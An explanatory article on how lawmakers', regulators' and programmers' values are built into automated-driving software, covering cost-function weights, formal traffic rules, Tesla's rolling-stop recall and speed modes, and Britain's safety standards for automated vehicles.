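# How driving software encodes the values of lawmakers, regulators and programmers

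## How do value judgements get into driving software?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver, so nobody inside has to watch the road while the system is on. An automated vehicle is one that an ADS drives. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers and brakes the car, but it is driver assistance rather than an ADS because a person stays responsible and must be ready to take over at any moment.

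Driving calls for judgements that people seldom put into words, such as how close to pass a cyclist or how much to slow for somebody who might step into the road. People have to supply an ADS with these judgements in advance, as rules, numbers and examples, so their views about safety, speed and obeying the law shape how it drives.

This is already part of everyday traffic in a number of cities. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, leads the field. Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026) reports that it was providing more than 500,000 paid trips a week with 3,500 vehicles in June 2026, and in September Waymo said it carried passengers without a human driver in 14 cities. Tesla runs a smaller service in Texas and Florida. The three companies ranked behind Waymo in the index Axios reported are Chinese (Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide), and they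 sell rides through partners such as Uber in parts of Europe, Asia and the Middle East. Apollo Go and WeRide have also started pilot projects in Switzerland, according to IMO (2026), a mobility institute at the University of St. Gallen. In London, the British developer Wayve (2026) and Uber opened a service in September, though with a human still behind the wheel, according to CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026).

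### One moment at the kerb

Suppose an automated vehicle is travelling along a city street at 50 km/h. A pedestrian stands at the kerb forty metres ahead, half turned towards the road. The vehicle will reach her in just under three seconds. She may wait or step out.

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) traces the classical design from its origins to its present decline. In this design, separate programs deal with this moment one after another. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) collect raw data, and the software locates the vehicle on a map. Perception software then detects and classifies the objects around the vehicle and estimates their positions and speeds. Here it identifies a pedestrian standing still at the kerb.

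Detecting a person already involves a value judgement, because detection is never certain. Developers still find it hard to make software distinguish people from shop mannequins, humanoid delivery robots and street advertisements with people in them (Berk, 2024, *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?*). Somebody has to decide how confident the software must be before the vehicle treats a shape as a person. A low threshold makes the vehicle brake for posters, which irritates its passengers and may surprise the driver behind, but with a high threshold it will eventually fail to brake for a person.

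Prediction software then forecasts where each object will be over the next few seconds. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a complete planner with open code, so readers can see how one such system does this. A neural network predicts each road user's most likely path and a bell-shaped spread of other possible positions around it. The software compares that spread with the path the vehicle might take and computes a probability of collision. For the woman at the kerb, the most likely forecast is that she stays where she is, but there is a small probability that she will be in the lane.

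The planner is the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed for the next few seconds. The one that Geisslinger and colleagues built at the Technical University of Munich generates many candidate paths, which here would include keeping speed, easing off and braking hard. It works out how each would affect every road user, gives each a penalty score, and picks the path with the lowest. The vehicle follows that path for a single time step, then the planner repeats the calculation. Control software turns the chosen path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

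The planner calculates a risk for each person, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. The probability is mostly a technical matter, but severity is harder to separate from ethics. Geisslinger and colleagues put severity on a scale from 0 to 1 and estimated it from American crash records, using the speeds and masses of the parties and the angle and place of impact. They defined it as the chance of at least a serious injury, partly to avoid having to say whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. They left out property damage and the age and sex of the person at risk. Another team could have made each of these choices differently and produced a planner that worked just as well technically.

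### The price of a collision

To compare paths the planner uses a cost function, a formula that gives each path a total; the vehicle drives the path with the lowest one. In ordinary driving the Munich planner adds up three things:

total cost = cost of risk + cost of discomfort + cost of lost mobility

Mobility here means reaching the destination quickly, which often conflicts with safety because lower speeds are safer. A weight is the number that sets how much an item counts in the sum.

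A hypothetical example shows how a weight affects whether a vehicle slows for a pedestrian at the kerb. The software assigns a penalty of 1 to a short delay and 10,000 to hitting the pedestrian. Keeping speed has an expected penalty of 10,000 times the chance of a collision. If slowing down removes any chance of a collision, its penalty is always 1, so the vehicle slows when the chance of a collision at its current speed exceeds 1 in 10,000. If the collision penalty were 1,000 instead, the vehicle would slow only when that chance exceeded 1 in 1,000.

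| Chance of a collision at unchanged speed | Expected cost if a collision costs 10,000 | Expected cost if a collision costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 20: slow down | 2: slow down |
| 1 in 5,000 | 2: slow down | 0.2: drive on |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.2: drive on | 0.02: drive on |

The two vehicles have the same sensors and the same forecast of what the pedestrian will do, but they differ in a number that someone chose. They behave the same way when the danger is obvious or negligible, and differently when it is in between, as it probably is for the woman at the kerb.

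The break-even chance is the cost of the delay divided by the cost of the collision, so only the ratio matters. A company could therefore make its vehicles less careful by raising the cost assigned to delay, without changing the cost assigned to an injury. Real cases are more complicated. If slowing only halves the chance of a collision, the break-even point rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. A slower impact also does less harm, which favours braking, but hard braking may endanger the people in the car behind. Braking then involves dividing risk among several people, and planners differ on whose risk they count. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), for example, weighs travel efficiency against risk from the vehicle's own perspective and from that of others.

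Programmers can also write a risk limit directly into the planner, which it may not exceed just to save time. Geisslinger and colleagues call theirs the maximum acceptable risk, and give the example of a car behind a group of cyclists. If overtaking carries a risk above the limit and the car can stay behind them, the planner rules out overtaking, however slow the cyclists are. The planner considers paths above the limit only when no path falls within it, and then it compares them on risk alone, ignoring comfort and mobility. The limit cannot be zero, because a machine that accepts no risk of collision does not move, which engineers call the freezing robot problem.

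In Berk's article, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, chief technology officer of Mobileye, which supplies driving software to many large carmakers, describes the trade-off between safety and speed as the one thing that affects "99% of the moral questions around autonomous vehicles". By adjusting the parameters that control this trade-off, he says, Mobileye can make a car drive too recklessly, too cautiously, or naturally enough to pass for human. The percentage is a figure of speech, and it comes from an executive whose company sells software with this adjustment. His claim does fit the example of the kerb, where nobody has to choose between victims but the setting still affects how many people get hurt in a year. But it leaves open whose safety is being traded for whose speed. At the kerb, a more cautious setting delays the passenger to protect the pedestrian. Melissa Cefkin, an anthropologist who has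 worked with Nissan and Waymo, tells Berk that such decisions become ethical when one asks whose interests they serve.

### Written rules and learned policies

Unlike the systems described so far, many newer ones have no specific place where a programmer could point to a value. Monash Lens' *The case for coding automated vehicles with human values* explains that developers program values explicitly into systems that run on written knowledge, and implicitly, through learning, into neural networks. A learned driving policy is driving behaviour that a network acquires from data or simulated practice instead of written rules. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code in 2024 with a single network that takes in camera images and operates the controls. This design is usually called "end-to-end", which can mislead. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End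 Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that such systems still have internal structure, but differ from other designs because developers train the parts together to improve the final driving behaviour.

Training commonly has two stages. In imitation learning, the network practises predicting what human drivers did with the wheel and pedals until it drives much as they do. It picks up their lane position, how they merge and about how early they slow at the kerb. Developers use their judgement to choose whose driving to collect and which of it to count as good, but the network also picks up habits that nobody meant to teach it. Imitation works poorly in rare situations because there are few examples and people react inconsistently.

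In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the network drives through difficult cases, many of them simulated, and earns a reward for desirable results. Nebot and Berrio Perez list larger safety margins, smoothness and fewer human interventions. A developer who rewards both smooth progress and a wide margin has to decide how much of one to trade for the other, which is the same kind of judgement as setting a penalty for a collision. But the numbers that set this trade-off apply during training, and afterwards no line of code holds the figure 10,000. An engineer who wants the vehicle to slow sooner at kerbs has to change the data or the rewards, retrain the network and test whether its behaviour changed as intended.

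Some designs combine the two. Nvidia runs a learned policy alongside a conventional rule-based system. An evaluator switches to the rules when confidence in the learned policy drops below a threshold, which someone must also set.

### Why this differs from a reflex

Human drivers also balance haste against caution, but Geisslinger and colleagues concede that they act mainly on instinct and do not reason about risk as the researchers' planner does. A driver who brakes too late for a pedestrian has had about a second to react, whereas the people who set an automated vehicle's weights had months and could consult colleagues. Cefkin expects the public to forgive a company less readily than an individual, and thinks the public is probably right to do so. The point is weaker for a learned policy, because its developers chose the data and rewards and may never have considered the specific situation,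 although they could still have tested for it.

The decision is also repeated across a whole fleet, so a risk that one driver might reasonably ignore on one afternoon becomes a steady number of injuries. Waymo was providing 500,000 trips a week in June. If each trip included one encounter in which the vehicle kept its speed at a risk just under the break-even point, there would be about 50 collisions with pedestrians every week at a break-even point of 1 in 10,000, and about 500 at 1 in 1,000. No service could survive that many collisions in either case, so the penalties for a collision in the kerb example are far too low for real use.

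The company can later change these judgements across the entire fleet by retraining the policy or altering a weight and sending the new version to every vehicle. Any mistake in the new version spreads just as fast. By contrast, when a human driver learns from a bad experience, only that driver's behaviour changes.

### Who decides what

Legislators set limits on driving software through traffic law and by banning it from weighing certain factors at all. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that a speed limit in a town already balances acceptable danger against the flow of traffic. It does so for all road users at once, without anybody having to state a figure for the acceptable risk.

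Regulators write and apply the standards that a vehicle must meet before and after it goes on the road. In the United States, Tesla recalled cars with its Full Self-Driving software after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration objected that some of them could roll through stop signs. Many human drivers do the same, so the regulator in effect decided that the software should follow the written law rather than local custom. Shalev-Shwartz would like regulators to make more of these decisions. He tells Berk that Mobileye can tune its system to the way people drive in any given city, but that the authorities should decide whether that is desirable.

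Within those limits, companies choose how fast, how assertively and where their vehicles drive. Volvo has said that its automated vehicles will keep to the speed limit and drive calmly. Mobileye's software would let a sports car drive more aggressively than a minivan. Ride-hailing companies have a commercial interest in faster driving, because a vehicle that arrives sooner can make more trips. The choice of service area also determines who can use the vehicles. In October 2026 Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory in five of its markets, but residents beyond the new boundaries still have to travel some other way.

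Programmers turn all this into weights, thresholds and training data, often with little guidance. Geisslinger and colleagues wanted a social consensus to set the weights in their planner and declined to propose final ones. But they needed numbers to run their simulations, so they weighted each of their ethical principles equally, which is itself a value judgement.

Owners are the last to add their value judgements, by choosing driving modes such as "comfort" or "sport". A research system in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) goes much further. The user types a request in ordinary language, and a language model resets the weights in the vehicle's cost function, each a whole number from 0 to 10. The model is instructed to explain the changes in simple terms, without mentioning weights, parameters or cost. An owner in a hurry would learn that the car will drive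 more briskly, but not which weight was lowered to allow it.

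## How do traffic laws written for people become instructions for a machine?

Legislators wrote traffic law for people and left much of it to the driver's judgement. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that underlies the road rules of most European countries, requires drivers to keep a "sufficient" distance from the vehicle in front to avoid hitting it if it suddenly slows or stops, but gives no figure in metres. Many American states likewise require a speed that is "reasonable and prudent". A court can decide after a crash whether a driver met such a standard, but planning software needs a number before the vehicle moves, so somebody at the company developing it has to choose one.

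*Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022), a paper on how to guarantee that vehicles obey traffic rules, explains that these rules depend on where road users are in relation to each other, rather than on exact measurements, because people must be able to apply them reliably. A driver can see who reached a junction first, but cannot tell whether an approaching car is travelling at 48 km/h or 53 km/h.

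Even a numerical speed limit leaves programmers a choice. British police normally take no action against a driver in a 30 mph zone below about 35 mph, and most drivers know there is some leeway. A programmer could set the vehicle's maximum at 30, at 35, or at the speed of the surrounding traffic. At 30 the vehicle obeys the law as written, but may hold up traffic moving at 34. With either of the other settings it drives as people do, but the company has decided in advance to let it break the law.

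The two bodies that advise on law reform in Great Britain decided against having governments translate traffic laws into instructions for machines. *Automated Vehicles* (2021), by the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, concluded that nobody could write a "digital highway code" with precise values for every case, because regulators would have to foresee every situation on the road. It proposed a forum in which developers and regulators would work out together how road rules apply to automated vehicles, and an overwhelming majority of those who responded to the idea supported it. For now, engineers do most of the translating, using several methods they have developed.

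### Rules in temporal logic

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, describe traffic rules as "fuzzy and not well defined". They argue that someone must put a rule into a formal language before planning software can take account of it or a tester can check whether a vehicle obeyed it. They use linear temporal logic, which adds words about time, such as "always", "next" and "until", to the "and", "not" and "if" of ordinary logic.

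The rule that a driver must stop at a stop sign before entering the junction shows how this works. The programmer first breaks it down into simple statements that the software can mark as true or false at every moment:

- *arrives*: the vehicle has just come within 20 metres of the stop line
- *stopped*: the vehicle is standing at the line
- *enters*: the vehicle is crossing the line into the junction

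The programmer then joins them into a formula:

□ ( arrives → ( ¬enters W stopped ) )

The square means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", ¬ means "not", and W means that the statement on its left must stay true until the one on its right becomes true. The whole formula means that whenever the vehicle arrives at a stop sign, it does not enter the junction until it has stopped at the line. A test program can check a journey's log and report any moment when the formula fails.

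The formula is exact, but someone has to choose how to define its terms. A speed sensor rarely reads exactly zero, so they must decide whether "stopped" means below 0.1 km/h or below 1 km/h, and for how long. They must also decide how close to the line counts as "at the line". If it means anywhere within 20 metres, a vehicle that waits third in a queue has already satisfied the rule and may then cross the line without stopping again, but if it means only the last half metre, a vehicle that stops a little early to leave room for a wheelchair user breaks the rule.

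Esterle and colleagues wrote a set of machine-readable traffic rules for dual carriageways and evaluated them on a public dataset. In a larger set, two rules that each make sense may be impossible to obey together. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes finding these conflicts by turning each rule into a timed automaton, a diagram of the states a vehicle can be in and the moves it may make between them, with clocks attached. Running several of these diagrams side by side can reveal rules that conflict. Programmers then know about the conflict before a vehicle meets it on the road, but they still have to decide which rule takes priority.

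The formulas also don't fully determine how a vehicle drives. The system in *Correct by Design Coordination* calculates how much free space the traffic rules allow each vehicle, and its "greedy" speed policy accelerates as hard as possible to use that space. A gentler policy could satisfy the same rules, and passengers and pedestrians would notice the difference.

### A formula for a safe distance

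Mobileye, the supplier of driving software, tackled the vague words directly. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of the minimum that every automated vehicle should do to be safe. They wanted a common standard that outsiders could read and check. The best-known part of RSS gives the smallest safe gap between a vehicle and the one in front:

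d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| d | smallest safe gap | the result |
| v_r, v_f | speeds of the rear and front vehicles | 20 m/s each (72 km/h) |
| ρ | time the rear vehicle takes to respond | 0.5 s |
| a | hardest the rear vehicle might accelerate before it responds | 2 m/s² |
| b_min | least braking the rear vehicle will then apply | 4 m/s² |
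| b_max | hardest the front vehicle might brake | 8 m/s² |

The formula describes a worst case in which the front vehicle suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear vehicle takes half a second to respond and may speed up in that time, so it covers 10 metres at its original speed plus another 0.25 metres from accelerating. It is then doing 21 m/s and needs 55.1 metres to stop when braking at 4 m/s². The front vehicle travels 25 metres before it stops, which gives the rear vehicle that much more room. The gap must therefore be at least 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or 40.4 metres.

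None of this is controversial as physics, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Safe gap | Gap in seconds at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 40.4 m | 2.0 |
| Rear vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 22.0 m | 1.1 |
| Front vehicle never brakes harder than 6 m/s² | 32.0 m | 1.6 |
| Rear vehicle takes 1 s to respond | 56.5 m | 2.8 |

Each of these values favours somebody. A high b_min lets vehicles drive closer together, so more fit on the road, but it commits the rear vehicle to harsh braking in an emergency, which is unpleasant for its occupants and dangerous for a motorcyclist close behind. A developer who sets a low b_max assumes that the driver in front will never brake with full force, and one who sets a short ρ is confident in the company's own sensors and computers. The value of a matters less, but a developer who sets it to zero assumes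 that the vehicle never speeds up just as trouble starts ahead.

A wrong assumption about braking can cause a crash. Suppose the developer assumes the automated vehicle can brake at 6 m/s², so it follows 22 metres behind the car in front, but the road is wet and it can brake at only 4 m/s². If the car in front then brakes at 8 m/s², the automated vehicle hits it at about 44 km/h, even though it kept the distance its software calculated as safe.

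A mathematical proof does not remove this difficulty. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to show that vehicles obeying RSS do not collide with the vehicle ahead. The proof also applies to the computer code that the researchers derived from the model. This rules out mistakes in the reasoning, but the guarantee holds only if real cars and roads behave as the model assumes.

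How cautious the assumptions should be depends partly on custom. RSS is meant to permit assertive driving and rule out aggressive driving. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) treats both notions as dependent on what a particular society accepts. A gap that seems normal on a motorway in one country may feel like tailgating in another. If an automated vehicle leaves 40 metres where everyone else leaves 20, other drivers will keep moving into the space, and it will have to drop back each time.

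IEEE 2846, a standard published by the engineering association IEEE in 2022, addresses part of this problem. It lists the kinds of assumption about other road users that a safety model has to make in common situations, such as how hard the vehicle ahead may brake. It does not prescribe the values, so two companies can both follow it while one assumes braking of 6 m/s² and the other 8 m/s². Some who responded to the British law commissions wanted the proposed forum to specify values for such worst-case assumptions, which would have moved the choice from companies to a more public body.

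### Ranking rules that conflict

A vehicle with a complete set of exact rules will still sometimes be unable to obey all of them. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method for handling these conflicts, which they used on the cars of nuTonomy, a developer of automated vehicles. A rulebook is a set of rules in order of priority. Each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it, so straying ten centimetres over a line scores better than straying a metre.

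Suppose an automated vehicle is behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line and no oncoming traffic. Its rulebook has three rules, in descending order of importance: leave the cyclist 1.5 metres of room, stay on the correct side of the line, and avoid delay.

| Manoeuvre | Room for cyclist | Centre line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0.9 m too little | obeyed | none |
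| Pass by crossing the line | obeyed | 1 m over | none |
| Stay behind | obeyed | obeyed | 40 s |

The software compares the manoeuvres on the first rule and rejects squeezing past the cyclist. Staying behind and crossing the centre line are equal on that rule, so the software compares them on the second and rejects crossing the line. The vehicle stays behind the cyclist. If the programmer had ranked avoiding delay above keeping to the vehicle's side of the centre line, the vehicle would have crossed the line and passed.

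When rules are ranked, no delay is long enough to justify crossing the centre line, whereas in a cost function that adds up weights, a long enough delay eventually outweighs the violation. Ranking makes the priorities easier to read and to argue about, because a lawyer can understand "cyclist's room before centre line" without knowing what a penalty of 10,000 means. But strict ranking can produce absurd results, such as treating a one-centimetre shortfall in the cyclist's room as worse than an hour's delay to the twenty cars behind. Developers can avoid this by ignoring very small violations, but they then have to decide what counts as very small, which brings back the kind of threshold that ranking had made unnecessary.

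Censi and colleagues allow a rulebook to rank its rules only partially. Two rules may share a rank or have no order between them, in which case the rulebook may not determine which manoeuvre is better. They also worked out which changes people can make to a rulebook without changing its existing priorities. In principle, a legislature could fix the order of the most important rules and leave a city or a company to fill in the rest.

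### When may the software break a rule?

In the example, the vehicle stayed behind the line, which caused at most a short wait. Human drivers would often have crossed it, sometimes rightly. In their first consultation paper, from November 2018, the British law commissions asked the public about three kinds of rule-breaking.

One question was whether an ADS should ever be allowed to exceed the speed limit within the margin that police already tolerate. Another was whether it should be allowed to mount the pavement, which is normally an offence, to avoid a collision, let an emergency vehicle through or keep traffic moving. Some of these purposes matter much more than others. Mounting the pavement to avoid a collision may save a life, but doing so to ease congestion puts passengers' time ahead of pedestrians who have good reason to feel safe there, including blind people who may not know the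 vehicle is coming.

The most awkward question concerned edging through pedestrians. When a crowd leaves a stadium, drivers creep forward and people make way, and nobody calculates the chance that someone won't. A vehicle that never creeps could wait for an hour, and pedestrians who learn that it always yields could block it for fun. But creeping works only because people believe the vehicle might touch them. The commissions asked whether it could ever be acceptable to program a vehicle so that a pedestrian who stayed put would face some chance of injury. This wording makes an ordinary habit sound much worse, although the pedestrian's risk may be no higher than with a human driver.

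The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission held that automated vehicles must obey the existing road rules, while noting that obeying them blindly can cause problems. By 2021 they had not drawn up a list of permitted breaches, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for general safety principles instead.

A group at Stanford University and Ford gave a more definite answer, known as the exceptional driving principles. Chris Gerdes, an emeritus professor of mechanical engineering who worked on them, explains the reasoning in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023). Ford's policy is to always follow the law, and the group wanted to know whether that policy could apply to an automated vehicle. Besides the traffic code, they studied appeal court decisions and judges' instructions to juries. These describe a duty of care towards other road users, which drivers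 fulfil by obeying traffic laws except when they must break one to avoid a collision.

Gerdes gives the example of a vehicle that crosses a double yellow line to avoid hitting a bicycle when there is no oncoming traffic. He says the vehicle may have violated the traffic code but has not broken the law, because it did what was necessary while taking care of everyone else. If a car were coming, the vehicle could not swerve into its path, since that would shift the danger onto somebody who had done nothing wrong.

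Some people in the industry would allow more and favour "naturalistic" driving, in which an automated vehicle speeds when the humans around it speed. Gerdes replies that this has no legal basis, either for the vehicle or for a company that says it follows the law. Supporters could answer that a slow vehicle in fast traffic may cause collisions, so speeding is sometimes necessary in his sense too. But almost any habit of human drivers makes some collision slightly less likely, and if that justified breaking a rule, few rules would be left. The necessity exception makes more sense when limited to a particular collision that is about to happen.

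Even when the law lets a car cross the line if necessary to avoid a collision, a programmer has to decide how likely the collision must be before crossing counts as necessary, and how sure the software must be that the other lane is empty. Braking is often an alternative. A jury can consider all this afterwards using the facts of one case, but the software needs thresholds that apply to every bicycle the car encounters.

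The principles also don't let a vehicle cross a double yellow line to pass a parked van, because no collision threatens. The vehicle has to wait, perhaps for a long time, while human drivers go round. British law already lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if the way is clear. Where the law has no such exception, Gerdes's approach leaves legislators to add one. This is slower than letting each company decide, but it keeps the decision with legislators, whom voters can remove.

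### Tesla's rolling stops

On 20 October 2020, without waiting for legislators, Tesla sent out a software update with a feature called "rolling stop", which let a car pass a stop sign without stopping. The update went to a limited group of owners who were trying out an early version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving driver assistance. These details come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), in which Tesla described the feature to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator.

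The car would roll through at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h), but only if all of the following were true:

1. The owner had switched the feature on in the settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop, where drivers from every direction must stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. It had detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It had detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
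6. Visibility was good enough.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. Tesla had written what reads much like a statutory exception, allowing rolling stops where it considered them fairly harmless, with a speed limit and safeguards for vulnerable road users. A legislature might conceivably have passed something similar, but Tesla had no authority to make the exception, and the pedestrians at those junctions had no say in it. The safeguards also depended on the software detecting everyone. A full stop gives a car more time to detect a child it missed on the approach, and the feature removed that time when the software had detected nobody.

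The feature was in use for fifteen months. Tesla met NHTSA to discuss it on 10 and 19 January 2022, and on 20 January decided on what its report describes as a voluntary recall of 53,822 vehicles. Tesla estimated that all of them had the defect, although no part had failed and the software was working as its designers intended. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the feature. It disabled the feature through another software update, due to start reaching cars in early February, so owners did not have to visit a garage.

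The absence of known crashes is weak evidence that rolling stops are safe, because the feature had few users and worked only at very low speeds. But NHTSA did not need a crash to act. According to the report, the safety risk is that entering such a junction without stopping may increase the chance of a collision.

### Tesla's faster driving modes

Tesla owners could once set the maximum speed for Full Self-Driving. In 2025, Tesla replaced this setting in version 14 of the software with five speed profiles, from "Sloth" to "Mad Max", according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026). Each profile sets both the car's speed and how often it overtakes and changes lanes, so an owner can no longer combine a brisk driving style with a modest top speed.

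In October 2025, Tesla introduced a driving profile called Mad Max. In its release notes, the company promised "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the next fastest profile, Hurry, as SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* reports. NHTSA asked Tesla for more information. It also said that the human driver is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*.

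The agency had already begun a wider investigation that month. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers almost 2.9 million vehicles and lists 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most reports describe cars running red lights or entering lanes for oncoming traffic. *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a long list of questions the agency sent Tesla in December, defines the alleged defect in terms of signals, signs and lane markings. Neither document mentions speed profiles or speeding, although the first allows for other kinds of violation.

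That investigation moved slowly in 2026. In January, Tesla told the agency that it still had 8,313 records to review by hand and could review about 300 a day. NHTSA (2026) gave it until 23 February to submit that part of its response. In March, NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for another part, on software changes, to 13 April.

NHTSA thus treated the two features differently, and the way Tesla described them may be part of the reason. The rolling stop was a specific instruction to do something illegal, with the permitted speed written down. "Higher speeds than Hurry" is relative and doesn't specify whether the car will exceed the limit on a given road. IT之家 also reports owners' complaints that the profiles are unpredictable, with Standard driving too fast, Mad Max sometimes staying below the limit, and behavior changing from one update to the next. In August 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads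 Tesla's AI work, indicated that the company had no plans to bring back the maximum speed setting, which he called an "anti pattern", an engineering term for a common but poor design. Tesla wants the software to learn what the people in the car prefer, though the driver still pays the fine if the car speeds as a result.

In Europe, the argument has been about a numerical setting. European authorities must grant type approval, an official certificate that a vehicle design meets required standards, before a company can sell a system like this. The Dutch authority RDW gave Tesla's system provisional approval on 10 April 2026. RDW warns that the American and European versions of the software differ and are not directly comparable, so the complaints about Mad Max may not apply in Europe.

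The European version lets the driver choose a speed up to 50 per cent above the limit that the car detects, as the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026) explained in June. In a 50 km/h zone, the driver can choose 75 km/h, and a car needs more than twice as much distance to brake from that speed as from 50 km/h. The car adapts to the situation rather than driving constantly at the higher speed, and on Finnish motorways it cannot exceed the legal maximum of 120 km/h.

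Traficom reports two justifications for the offset: the car sometimes misreads the limit and would then travel too slowly, and a car that keeps strictly to the limit can disrupt traffic when other drivers do not. Traficom accepted that the offset allows flexibility, but said it "also enables intentional speeding". The agency noted that speeding is very common in Finland and may become just as common with this system. Misread signs could justify letting the driver correct an error, but hardly an allowance of half the limit on roads where the car has read the sign correctly. The second justification is the argument for naturalistic driving that Gerdes rejects.

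Tests in Belgium suggest that misreading can also make the car drive too fast. *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that a road safety group found the car speeding in most of the 30 km/h zones it tested around Brussels. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the car displayed the wrong limit in 90 per cent of the zones and averaged 44 km/h in 55 per cent of them. The car also repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on streets where Belgian law forbids this, although it otherwise drove fairly courteously around them. The group tested only six such streets. These look like failures to recognise local rules rather than decisions to break them, but the danger to cyclists is the same.

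In September the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) asked the European Commission and member states to reject two of the system's speed functions. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) objects to the offset on legal grounds. The other function lets the car match the speed of surrounding traffic when it cannot reliably determine the limit. The vote on EU-wide approval, which Traficom had expected in October, may be held on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

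Unlike the systems above, Tesla's robotaxis have no driver who can take the blame, at least while their ADS is driving. On 9 October 2026 NHTSA, the American regulator, opened a review of a petition alleging that they exceed posted limits in active school zones. Its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are involved and records no crashes. The petitioner supplied three videos, and the agency has yet to decide whether to investigate further. If the allegation is correct, NHTSA will not be able to answer, as it did with Mad Max, that the human driver is responsible.

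## How safe must an automated vehicle be, and for whom?

When no human driver is responsible, somebody has to decide in advance how well an automated vehicle must drive. Any standard allows some deaths and injuries, and engineering cannot determine how many are acceptable. Regulators make that judgement when they set the standard for approval.

### Five possible standards

Before Britain legislated, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission consulted on three safety standards. An automated vehicle could be required to be as safe as a careful and competent driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Others have proposed a numerical target, such as having a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. In 2017, a German government ethics commission adopted another standard, "positive risk balance",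 which requires automated vehicles to cause less harm overall than human driving would.

To illustrate how far these standards could differ, suppose human drivers as a whole have 100 injury crashes per 100 million miles, and careful and competent drivers have 60.

| Standard | Injury crashes allowed per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| Safer than the average driver | Up to 99 |
| Equal to a careful and competent driver | Up to 60 |
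| No fault accidents | None that the vehicle causes, any number that others cause |
| Numerical target of 80 per cent fewer | Up to 20 |
| Positive risk balance | No fixed number, but total harm on the roads must fall |

The average driver is an easy standard to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A vehicle could meet that standard and still have 90 crashes over a distance in which a careful driver would have 60, so a careful driver who switched to it would raise her risk of a crash by half.

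A ban on at-fault accidents is less strict than it sounds, because it leaves out many accidents that an automated vehicle could prevent. If the vehicle brakes abruptly for a plastic bag and the car behind runs into it, the driver behind will usually get the blame. The ban also gives a company little reason to protect a pedestrian who carelessly steps into the road.

Positive risk balance resembles the average-driver standard, but it also depends on what the automated vehicles replace. Harm falls a great deal if they replace drunk drivers, but it may rise if they replace buses, even if they crash less per mile than the average car.

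Everyone who responded to the commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but on little else. The commissions recommended that the law require the transport secretary to publish a safety standard, which would leave the choice of standard to a politician who answers to Parliament.

### How Britain chose

The Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. To be authorised, a vehicle must be capable of driving itself "safely and legally". The Act leaves the meaning of "safely" to a statement of safety principles, which the transport secretary must write with two aims. Automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads should be safer with them than without them. The second aim amounts to a positive risk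 balance, though it isn't called that.

The Act therefore allows a standard higher than that of a careful and competent driver. From June to September 2025, the Department for Transport ran a call for evidence, mainly on whether to set one. The department's *Summary of responses and next steps* (2026) reports 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. Eleven came from safety and road user groups, nine from insurers, seven from developers and manufacturers, and none from a disability group.

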